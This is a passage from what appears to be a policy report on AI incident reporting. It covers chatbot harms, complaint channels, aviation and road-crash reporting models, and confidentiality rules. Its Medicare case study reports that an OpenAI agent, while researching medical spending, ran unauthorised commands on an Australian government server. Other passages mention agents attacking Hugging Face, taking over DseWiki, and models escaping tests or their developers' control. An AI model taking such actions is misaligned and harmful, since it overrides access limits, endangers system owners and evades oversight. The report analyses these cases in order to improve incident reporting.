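The main case study concerns conversations in which Americans seek help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It counts a reply as harmful if it encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. The team estimated that 34 million people in the US used chatbots each week in January 2024, and 243 million in December 2025. It then applied OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and multiplied the resulting number of conversations by the estimated share of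 undesirable answers.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking help (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm grew more slowly than use, so the case counts as mitigating. In a simulation that allowed for errors in all four estimates, mitigating received a weight of 58.6%, unclassifiable 31.6% and escalating 9.8%. The case is still a cause for concern, because there were an estimated 1.6 million more harmful conversations in 2025 than in 2024. However, a raw count of incidents would have wrongly suggested that each conversation was becoming more dangerous.

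The team calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesirable answers, so dividing harm by exposure gives that share back. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore rests almost entirely on OpenAI's test results for its own models, which the team applied to all other companies' models. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for those tests, so the true share of undesirable answers in 2024 may have been well below 60%. The direction of the trend is more believable than the totals, but it may not hold for companion apps popular with teenagers, which OpenAI's figures do not cover.

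Comparing whole years also hides short episodes. If a developer releases a dangerous update in March and withdraws it in April, the effect may not be visible in the annual totals. The method also needs an estimate of how many opportunities for harm there were, which is hard to find when people cause harm on purpose. In further case studies, the team could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose their attempts and most failed attacks go unreported.

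The method is of little use for rare catastrophic events because it needs enough events in two periods to estimate a trend. An AI model's first escape from a test, for example, would have no earlier figure to compare with. The paper also acknowledges that the method will not identify new ways in which AI causes harm.

### Checking news data against mandatory reports

For most kinds of AI harm, nobody can test whether a trend in the news matches reality. Self-driving cars in California are an exception, because companies testing them must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these official records with the AI Incident Database, which depends largely on press reports.

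One scheme borrows from epidemiology the idea that a harm passes through phases, and lists six: no evidence that the harm has occurred, rare occurrence, rapid expansion without effective controls, a persistently high level without effective controls, a persistent but controlled level, and rare occurrence under control. A government could match its response to the phase, for instance by requiring incident reports when a harm is expanding and audits when it persists.

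The researchers applied the same statistical rules to data from both sources for January 2019 to February 2025. The rules placed the two sources in the same phase in only 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. On a standard agreement scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.062. The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123. Allowing for reporting delays raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

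The database recorded no incident in 54% of the months, yet companies reported at least one collision in every month. Many of the collisions were probably too minor for the press, so this gap doesn't measure under-reporting alone. But regulators who relied on the news would also have missed larger changes, because only two of the five shifts in the pattern of collisions in the official data appeared in the news data.

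Abraham and colleagues also used the mileage figures to calculate incidents per mile. The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. They suggest that more driving, not declining safety, accounted for the incidents. Their explanation may be right, but the decline in the rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274), so the data do not establish that the cars became safer.

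The researchers conclude that experts should decide the phase, using statistics as one input. To show how, they read the news reports themselves and identified the main changes in risk from the arrival of new operators in California and the departure of one, Cruise, after an accident in October 2023. The method is plausible, but this was a weak test of it because no independent panel took part and the researchers had already analysed the official collision data.

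Their second case, deepfakes, relied heavily on judgement because there were no official figures for use. The database held 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a stand-in for use, the researchers counted how many programmers had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They used Google searches to correct for publicity. The adjusted risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, while the raw number of incidents did not surge until 2023.

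The rise appeared under several settings of the model, so it probably isn't an accident of the method. But all of those settings used GitHub bookmarks, which measure programmers' interest and are weak evidence about people who make deepfakes with a ready-made app. The six-phase rules put the period since 2022 in the controlled phase, but the researchers called it uncontrolled because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk at a structural level. Two regulators with the same figures could reasonably choose different phases and respond differently.

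Better data, unlike better formulas, could settle that disagreement. California's rules for self-driving cars require a prompt report of each collision and a yearly report of miles driven, so the state has both the number of events and the amount of use. A chatbot operator could similarly report grave cases promptly and disclose each year how many conversations each version of its model had held. California's companion chatbot law does not require operators to disclose that number.

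## Who files the report: developers, users and affected people

Drug regulators receive reports from patients, doctors and manufacturers, who notice different things. An AI regulator would similarly need reports from developers, deployers and affected people, because each group knows only part of what happened. All of them can have reasons not to report.

### What each party can see

Developers hold the logs, so they can often reconstruct in a day what an outsider might never find out. But they rarely see the consequences. If a chatbot gives a man dangerous advice about his heart medicine, the log ends when he closes the app, and the developer won't learn that he collapsed the next day unless somebody reports it.

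Deployers see how the software is used in practice. A hospital, for example, knows which patients got worse after a doctor followed the software's advice. But a deployer that reports harm often implicates itself. An employer can't report that its software discriminated without admitting that its hiring did. Quietly switching to another supplier is easier, but then the old supplier's other customers don't learn of the harm.

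Affected people feel the harm, sometimes before anyone else notices it, but they may not know that AI was involved. EU law only partly addresses this. Chatbots have had to identify themselves as automated since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Act also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is used in decisions about them, and lets those people ask what role it played, as De Gregorio and Demková (2024) explain in *The Constitutional Right to an Effective Remedy in the Digital Age*. But the Omnibus postponed the duty to tell them to December 2027, and De Gregorio and Demková think the right to an explanation is too ambiguous to settle how much the system influenced a decision.

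People who do know may still not file a report. Reporting takes time, may reveal what they told a chatbot in private, and doesn't benefit them unless somebody acts on the report.

Companies rely on people to notice faults even in systems that they monitor automatically. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan et al., 2025) found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Monitoring of the generative services was immature. Nearly half of these services were still in development or preview, and they had about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 in other services. Users often caught invalid model output, which is much harder to detect automatically than a dead server.

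The 38.3% figure is weaker evidence for public reporting than it seems, because it includes reports from engineers as well as customers and covers faults in live services, few of which would have injured anyone or violated their rights. Still, it shows that a regulator shouldn't assume developers' automated systems will catch everything.

### When it pays a company to report

A company that knows about an incident has to decide whether to disclose it. Let R be the cost of reporting, including lawsuits, bad publicity and staff time. Let p be the chance that the incident comes out anyway, and F the extra penalty for having concealed it. If exposure costs the company R plus F, then silence costs it p × (R + F) on average. A company that cares only about money will report when

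p > R / (R + F)

Suppose R is $10 million and the company has annual revenue of $20 billion. California's SB 53 caps the penalty for failing to report at $1 million per violation, so the company would report only if it thought the chance of exposure was above 91%. The EU caps the fine at 3% of annual revenue, so F could be as much as $600 million, and the company would report if it thought the chance was above 1.6%. For a company with revenue of $1 billion, the EU threshold is 25%. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the thresholds would usually be higher in practice.

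The calculation leaves out conscience, reputation for honesty and the risk that staff will quit in disgust, all of which can matter more than a fine. But it shows why reports from the public are useful even if a regulator investigates few of them. Each additional person who might speak up raises p, which gives the developer a stronger reason to report first.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges documents tabled in the Australian parliament into a timeline that shows how long each step took.

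| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
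| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had been assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found that it could run commands on the Medicare server through the public interface without a password. According to OpenAI's email, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

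OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Under most of the laws discussed so far, this was a minor event.

Apparently nobody knew about the intrusion for the first 54 days. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had missed it, and that Albanese said investigators would also examine that failure. OpenAI found the intrusion only by reviewing what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A reporting deadline would not have shortened those 54 days.

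OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. It may have needed some of that time to work out what its agent had done, but a company can send a short warning before it finishes investigating. The EU's Code of Practice sets a five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches. Counted from 12 August, that limit would have expired on 17 August, 24 days before the email. However, it covers only notice to the AI Office, so a company could meet it without telling the server's owner.

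Warning the owner was the urgent part, because OpenAI knew for four weeks about a flaw in a government server that a criminal could also have found. The flaw was still there when Services Australia checked in September. A rule for such events should set a separate deadline of a day or two for warning the affected system's owner.

The last delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI had written to an address for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff read the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI is partly to blame for choosing that address, but a country without a designated recipient for AI incidents can expect such messages to go to the wrong place. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. An affected organisation, too, may want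 to control when the public learns of its weaknesses, and it has a good reason to wait until it has fixed them.

This case doesn't fit the calculation above well. OpenAI reported the incident even though Australia had noticed nothing and the chance of exposure looked small. The company was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face, and outside researchers had just exposed its agents' activity on DseWiki, which may have made silence look riskier. It may also have thought that it should tell the Australians. The Australian government has since set up a taskforce, and Information Age expects the incident to strengthen the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

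### Three ways to reach the AI Office

The EU has gone further than most jurisdictions in giving outsiders somewhere to complain. By August 2026, when enforcement of the AI Act began, the AI Office had three channels:

| | Complaints tool | Downstream providers' channel | Whistleblower tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Any person or organisation | Companies that build a product on another company's general-purpose model | People professionally connected to a provider or deployer |
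| What it covers | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Duties of model providers under Articles 53 to 55 | Both |
| Anonymous? | No | No | Yes |

The complaints tool implements Article 85 of the AI Act for systems under the AI Office. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* notes that complainants need no connection to the company, so consumers and public interest groups can use the tool as well as the people harmed. In its *AI Act complaints tool*, the European Commission asks complainants for their identity and contact details, the country where the incident occurred, and a detailed description of the alleged infringement.

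To complain under the AI Act, a person has to allege that somebody broke the Act, not just describe a harm as they would in an incident report. Suppose an applicant in Lyon suspects in November 2026 that a hiring tool rejected her because of her surname. Most of the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so she may have suffered discrimination without any breach of the Act. She would probably do better to approach the French equality body.

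By 2028, a rejected applicant might not know whether to write to the AI Office or to the French market surveillance authority, because the answer would depend on who built the model inside the hiring tool, and she is unlikely to know that. The AI Office can forward a misdirected complaint if she agrees, but national procedures differ. The Hermes Center (2026) criticises Article 85 for leaving the details to each country, which could give people weaker protection in some countries than in others.

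The complaints tool also excludes Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, including the Article 55 duty to report serious incidents. A member of the public who believes that a frontier developer has hidden a serious incident therefore can't use it to report the matter. The researchers who discovered the agents on DseWiki could not have used any of the three channels unless they built products on OpenAI's models or had a professional connection to the company. Such people can still write to the AI Office, but they would have no procedure to rely on.

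Downstream providers can complain about alleged breaches of these duties under Article 89(2). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to email a signed form, explain why they qualify, and give enough information for the Commission to assess the complaint. These companies are well placed to notice problems. For example, a firm that runs a tutoring app on someone else's model will see its own users' complaints and can tell when the model's behaviour suddenly changes.

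They also have a strong reason not to complain, because they depend on the supplier they would be accusing. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the accused company can get access to the file to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps complainants' personal data for ten years after closing a case. The Commission promises confidentiality, but that protects a small company from the public more than from its supplier. Such companies would probably share more information if they could report a fault without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

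The case for requiring names is that officials can ask a named person for evidence, and that anonymous accusations are easy to invent. But the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which an anonymous insider can answer follow-up questions. A similar inbox could work for a small supplier or a user ashamed of a conversation.

### What a complainant is owed

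The Commission's pages on its complaint channels do not give the number of complaints received, so it is too early to judge how much people use the channels. According to the pages, complainants get a reference number, and the AI Office will tell them if their complaint falls outside its remit. The pages give no deadline for an answer and no assurance that complainants will learn the outcome.

Whistleblowers get much more follow-up. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether it can handle the case, and reports what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. An engineer who reports a biased lending model would learn what happened to her report, while a borrower the model rejected might not.

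Other EU laws also treat complainants better. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an authority may not reject a complaint mechanically or leave its substance unexamined, as CPD UK's *Complaint Handling Obligations in Data Protection Law* explains. Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform must give reasons for its decision on a user's complaint and may not leave that decision entirely to software. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an outside dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide, but the platform doesn't have to accept the result.

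The AI Act requires market surveillance authorities to handle complaints under the EU's general rules on product safety, which call for "appropriate checks". De Gregorio and Demková doubt that this phrase makes clear how well those authorities will deal with complaints about fundamental rights. They also point out that EU law imposes general duties of good administration, including a duty to give reasons for decisions, even where a particular statute does not mention them. A complainant might use these duties to demand an explanation, but she would need a lawyer and a decision to challenge.

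If the AI Office takes up a complaint, it can ask the company for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* distinguishes simple requests, which the company may ignore, from formal decisions, where an incomplete answer can lead to a fine. The complainant would have to seek compensation in court.

People who never hear back are unlikely to report a second time. But giving feedback takes staff time, and an office that had to investigate every report fully would soon have a backlog. A modest minimum would be to acknowledge each report, decide within a fixed period whether to look further, and explain that decision in a sentence or two.

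### CSET's three kinds of report

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes that an independent body receive three kinds of report. Mandatory reports come from organisations legally required to file them. Voluntary reports come from individuals and groups that an agency or professional body invites to report, usually under clear guidelines. Citizen reports come from the public, journalists and watchdog organisations.

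They argue that mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting each have gaps that the others can fill. Mandatory reporting misses incidents outside the law's scope, such as those involving a chatbot whose developer is too small to count as a frontier developer. Voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Citizen reporting, which the existing AI incident databases use, depends on volunteers and on which incidents become public.

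Dixon and Frase propose that a central authority set minimum requirements, which individual agencies could adapt to their own fields. They also propose an independent board to investigate the causes of significant incidents, like the boards that investigate transport accidents. They don't specify which incidents companies must report or how agencies should share and use the data, and governments disagree on both. SB 53 shows why the use of reports matters, since it does not require Cal OES to read those from the public.

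In 2025 Dixon and Frase followed this with a list of what a report should contain. Sidhu and colleagues summarise it as five components and note that it covers near misses as well as incidents. Hardly anyone could fill in all five alone:

| Component | Who is best placed to supply it |
|---|---|
| Type of incident | Whoever discovers it |
| Nature and severity of the harm | The affected person, or a deployer that sees the results |
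| Technical data | The developer |
| People and organisations affected | The deployer; the developer where logs identify the users |
| Surrounding context | The deployer |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI could describe the agent's actions, but only Services Australia could confirm the flaw and check whether anyone else had used it. When a suicide follows months of chatbot conversations, the family knows of the death and the developer can say which safeguards failed. A form that rejects incomplete answers would exclude many useful reports. If the form accepts them, the regulator has to get the missing information from someone else, which it can do only if it has the power to demand a company's records.

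### Whether public complaints are good enough

A common objection is that public complaints are mostly noise. People blame AI for things it didn't do, describe events vaguely, complain in bad faith, or complain to an office that can't help them. AI has made this worse because a chatbot can write ten pages of legal argument for anyone who asks.

AI has already contributed to a rise in complaints to two European bodies. Ireland's data protection regulator has had a surge in complaints as people use AI to compile them, and its commissioners have asked for "something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*). The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, received nearly 3,500 complaints in 2025, 54% more than the year before, partly because chatbots direct people there. Inquiries rose by only 19%,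 to 492 (The Brussels Times, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*).

These figures imply about 1,230 extra complaints and 79 extra inquiries, or about one extra inquiry for every 16 extra complaints. Before the surge, about one in five or six complaints led to an inquiry. The new complainants may have sent weaker complaints, or a team of about 75 people may have had no time to open more inquiries. Either way, a public reporting channel needs funding to sort the reports it receives.

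Experience with dangerous products suggests that sorting through users' complaints is worth paying for. American drivers complained to the road safety regulator for years about General Motors cars that stalled while moving, and the regulator twice decided against a formal investigation. In 2014 the company recalled the cars for a faulty ignition switch, which could also disable the airbags, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. Most of those drivers could not have named the faulty part, but they described the symptom correctly. The case shows that a regulator can miss a deadly defect by dismissing complaints from people without technical training. It doesn't prove that complaints are usually reliable, and the important ones are easier to pick out in hindsight.

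The reports that revealed heart inflammation in young men in the vaccine test described earlier came from a database open to patients as well as professionals. In the cloud services that Yan and colleagues studied, 6.6% of the incidents reported by people were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those reported by automated monitors. Many of these people were engineers, so the share of false alarms would probably be higher among reports from the public.

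Much of the remaining problem comes from offices asking the wrong questions. An office that requests a detailed description of a legal infringement encourages people to have a chatbot write it. If the office asked for the product, the date, what happened and a copy of the conversation, a frightened parent could answer in five minutes and staff could check the answers against the company's logs.

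## Public registers and confidential reports

A parent who sends in a copy of her child's conversation with a chatbot, or a company that describes how its model escaped a test, will probably reveal more if only a few officials will read the report. Confidentiality also avoids publishing details that an attacker could use, such as the flaw that let the model escape.

Public reports can inform people whom confidential reports may not reach. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face announced it, and a confidential report to a regulator might never have reached OpenAI. Public reports also let a rejected job applicant see that others have complained about the same hiring tool, and let researchers check a company's claims against its record.

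Publishing reports puts pressure on authorities too. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. If an agency keeps every report secret, it can ignore them without anyone noticing.

American transport agencies have tried both confidential reporting and public registers. The aviation system conceals who filed a report, while the register of automated-vehicle crashes names the companies involved.

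### How a pilot's report loses its name

In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began operating in April 1976.

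Anyone may file a report, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. For example, a pilot who misunderstands an instruction and descends 1,000 feet too low can describe the mistake on a form, usually online. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and decide how to handle it. Most of the analysts are former or current aviation workers, but they cannot work for an airline or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, while in this job.

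If the report reveals a hazard, NASA can't order repairs, but it sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. In 2023, for example, it sent one about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

The analysts combine reports about the same event and select some for closer study. They may phone the pilot to clarify her account. NASA then returns the part of the form with her name and contact details, without keeping a copy. It removes anything else that could identify her or the other people involved, and destroys the original report.

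The returned strip proves that she filed a report. She may need it, because the FAA can still learn about the descent from another source and find that she broke the rules. But under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified
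- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have done

The promise of confidentiality does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes accident reports to the FAA and investigators, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department, without removing the names. The system therefore mostly handles near misses and hazards. An AI version with the same exclusions would protect an engineer who reported that an AI had escaped without hurting anyone, but probably not one who reported that a chatbot had contributed to a death.

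NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports. Based on the number of reports received in 2025, NASA's *Supporting Statement* projects about 126,000 aviation reports a year at a contract cost of roughly $3 million, or about $24 each.

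Airlines forward about 85% of those reports to NASA from their own internal systems. Most reporters have therefore already told their employer, so the system depends on pilots trusting their airlines as well as NASA.

NASA publishes selected pilot reports in a searchable database, along with a monthly newsletter of excerpts and research studies. An older InvestigateWest article reported that staff fully processed and posted only about 20% of reports because funding had not kept up with the volume. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

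A pilot's incident report is nearly as useful without her name, because other pilots need to know which instruction misled her. In AI incident reports, the name of the system is often the useful part, since an employer needs to know which hiring tool is biased.

The aviation system also protects individuals, not companies. Its closest AI equivalent would be a confidential channel for engineers at AI laboratories. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would accept the aviation model, because the companies compete too fiercely to share information freely. They add that labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but that the AI industry has almost none.

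### Public crash reports with three optional secrets

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required reports of crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers systems that do all the driving, at least under certain conditions, and assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human driver stays responsible. A manufacturer or operator named in the order must report a crash if it was serious enough and the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

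The company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For fully automated systems, the same deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. The company must report those systems' less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

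The five days begin when the company receives notice of the crash, even if the only notice is an unverified allegation in a news article, a customer complaint or a lawsuit. This makes it harder for a company to delay the report by saying it is still investigating, as the provider of the biased hiring tool might do under the EU AI Act. Late or false reports can lead to penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

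NHTSA publishes the reports on its website and updates them every month. It removes personal information, but companies can claim confidentiality for only three fields:

- the version of the automated system
- whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions for which the company designed the system
- the written account of the crash

### What changed in 2025

Before the 2025 amendment took effect, one of President Trump's transition teams had recommended abolishing the programme, according to a Reuters report cited in Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. NHTSA kept it but reduced the work involved. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) lists the main changes:

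- The most urgent reports, previously due in one day, are now due in five.
- Many minor crashes no longer need a report, because of the new $1,000 damage threshold.
- Two companies need not report the same crash unless they have different information.
- Companies no longer send updates when nothing has changed, or monthly reports when they have had no crashes.
- The form is shorter.

NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319. Many of the hours saved were probably of little use, since reports that nothing happened rarely help investigators. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, objected that the amendment ended some useful reporting and did not do enough about companies that fail to report.

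In May 2026, NHTSA rejected requests to add near misses and total distance driven to the order, citing the burden on companies. Without distance, readers can't calculate a crash rate. NHTSA replied that it designed the order to reveal possible defects, not to compare companies, and that it can ask for mileage during an investigation. This may be enough for the regulator, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether one company's cars are becoming safer. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which could reopen the question of whether to require these data.

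### Tesla's redactions

Tesla has claimed all three exceptions on nearly all its driver-assistance reports. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek calculated that Tesla withheld the written account in 99.9% of them, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none.

The Washington Post sued for the missing information under the US Freedom of Information Act. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that Tesla's written crash accounts and its hardware and software versions were confidential because releasing them would harm Tesla competitively (Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records*, 2026). The judge was not persuaded that releasing the field about operating conditions would cause such harm. The ruling on the crash accounts is a little surprising because Tesla's competitors publish theirs, though theirs may reveal less.

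Tesla no longer claims confidentiality for its accounts of crashes involving its robotaxis, the driverless taxis it is testing in Austin, Texas. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) counted the crashes from Tesla's filings, but the accounts of what happened were still redacted. Tesla then refiled its older reports with the accounts included, covering 17 incidents between July 2025 and March 2026, according to Electrek. The accounts suggested that a human had been driving the car remotely in at least two of the crashes (Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, which relays TechCrunch), which someone who saw only the count might well have blamed on the software. In one of them, the remote operator sped up, drove over the kerb and hit a metal fence.

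An AI register would also need to decide whether developers can keep version numbers secret. If a chatbot's developer could do so, readers couldn't tell whether injuries had stopped after an update. NHTSA's rule sensibly limits secrecy to a short list of fields, but the version is a poor choice for that list.

### What California and the EU keep confidential

Under SB 53, California's public records law does not apply to developers' incident reports, their summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, or reports from employees whom the act protects as whistleblowers. The legislature reasoned that disclosure could endanger the public or interfere with the response to an incident. California's companion chatbot law, by contrast, requires the state to publish data from operators' reports.

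Cal OES may pass frontier developers' reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The act does not mention passing them to other developers. So even after one developer reports a danger to Cal OES, the others could remain unaware of it, like the other airlines in 1974.

The public will have to rely on the anonymised annual summary, which is due from January 2027. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The first summary could be very short, because none of the known escapes of 2026 clearly met the law's threshold.

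It is also doubtful that a summary can be anonymous when only a handful of companies file reports. Suppose there are five frontier developers and the summary describes one incident. A reader who knows nothing else has a 20% chance of guessing which company it was. Now suppose the reader knows that one developer paused its training that month, and that a developer with a reportable incident is ten times as likely to do so as one without. The chance that the incident was that developer's rises to

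(0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 71%.

If there were 1,000 equally likely reporters, the same clue would raise the chance from 0.1% to only about 1%. A pilot has this protection because so many other people file reports, but a frontier developer lacks it.

Cal OES could make the company harder to identify by removing details, for example by writing only that a model had evaded its developer's control and injured someone. Few people could identify the company from that summary, but nobody could learn from it how to prevent another incident. Including the cause would make the summary more useful but also make the company easier to identify. If the company has already announced the incident, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in July 2026, leaving out its name would not keep it anonymous.

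The confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the EU's AI Act require the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code, public and national security interests, and their own investigations. They may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. They may still exchange information, issue warnings, and share confidential material with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

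Article 78 limits who can see a report, but it doesn't stop the AI Office from using the report against the company that filed it, so the EU gives companies much less protection than the FAA gives pilots. Outsiders can ask the Commission for a copy under the EU's rules on access to documents, but those rules have exceptions for commercial interests and investigations.

These rules let the public learn so little that news outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had reported its agents' takeover of DseWiki. A public list of filings, with the company, date and kind of event, would have shown whether it had, without revealing how the agents behaved. The list would also show whether the AI Office ever responds. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor can't provide such a list because they are based on news reports.

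### India's plan to separate reporting from penalties

India has proposed a system closer to the aviation model. In January 2025, a government subcommittee on AI governance recommended a national database of AI incidents that would focus on reducing harm instead of finding fault. It said that reports should be confidential and that the database should not be used for enforcement or to penalise people for reporting. Public bodies that use AI would contribute first, and private companies could contribute voluntarily. The government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 kept the idea of a national database.

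The plan directly addresses companies' fear that a report will be used as evidence to fine them, but it does less about the other reasons they stay silent, such as lawsuits and bad publicity. Wei and Heim note that few companies joined the American railway reporting system modelled on NASA's, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. A voluntary Indian database would need to send its contributors useful warnings fairly soon.

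The no-penalty database would be more credible if a body without enforcement powers ran it. India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, already requires organisations to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. If CERT-In also ran the database, a company might doubt that the two kinds of report would stay separate. Many countries already have a body without enforcement powers. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every AI evaluation body in the 20 jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on its findings. This is usually a weakness, but it could help a body that receives confidential reports, as it helps NASA, provided that another agency can act on its alerts.

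A no-penalty rule suits near misses better than it suits discrimination. A rejected job applicant would reasonably object if a company could avoid punishment for a biased hiring tool by reporting it. The FAA's rule suggests a partial solution, since it bars the regulator from using the report itself but allows it to act on evidence from elsewhere. Under a similar rule, a company that reported its biased tool could still face a claim based on the employers' own records.

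### Four compromises between secrecy and publicity

A regulator can keep a report confidential at first and publish it later. This works well for an ordinary software flaw, because the details become much less dangerous once the owner has repaired it. It works less well for a flaw in the model itself because, as Wei and Heim point out, a model's unsafe behaviour is probabilistic and harder to remove than a security hole. If publication had to wait for a complete fix, it might never happen. A better rule would set a deadline, perhaps six months after the report, for the regulator to publish the details or explain why it needs more time.

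Delay is harder to justify for discrimination. Group B lost about 150 interviews a year because of the hiring tool described earlier, so it would lose about 25 more during a 60-day delay if nobody corrected the tool. The provider should at least tell the employers immediately. A short delay before the public announcement is reasonable, because the authority needs time to check that the gap is not due to chance.

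**Redacted public entries.** NHTSA's register shows that a regulator can publish most of a report and withhold a few fields. The Tesla dispute shows that companies will use whatever exceptions they get, so each exception needs a reason. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that redacts its published safety framework must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports could follow the same rule, though the regulator would hold the full version from the start.

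A warning to other developers could explain which safeguard failed and how to test for the same weakness, without naming the company or giving the full attack method. The recipients might guess the source, but they would be bound to keep it secret, and they could fix their own systems before any attacker read about the flaw. A neutral body should send the warnings, because a developer choosing the recipients could leave out its smaller competitors. That body would also have to exclude prices and business plans, so that safety meetings did not become a cover for collusion.

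This kind of sharing does little for victims of discrimination. Other vendors might check their own hiring tools for the same fault, but the rejected applicants would still not know about it.

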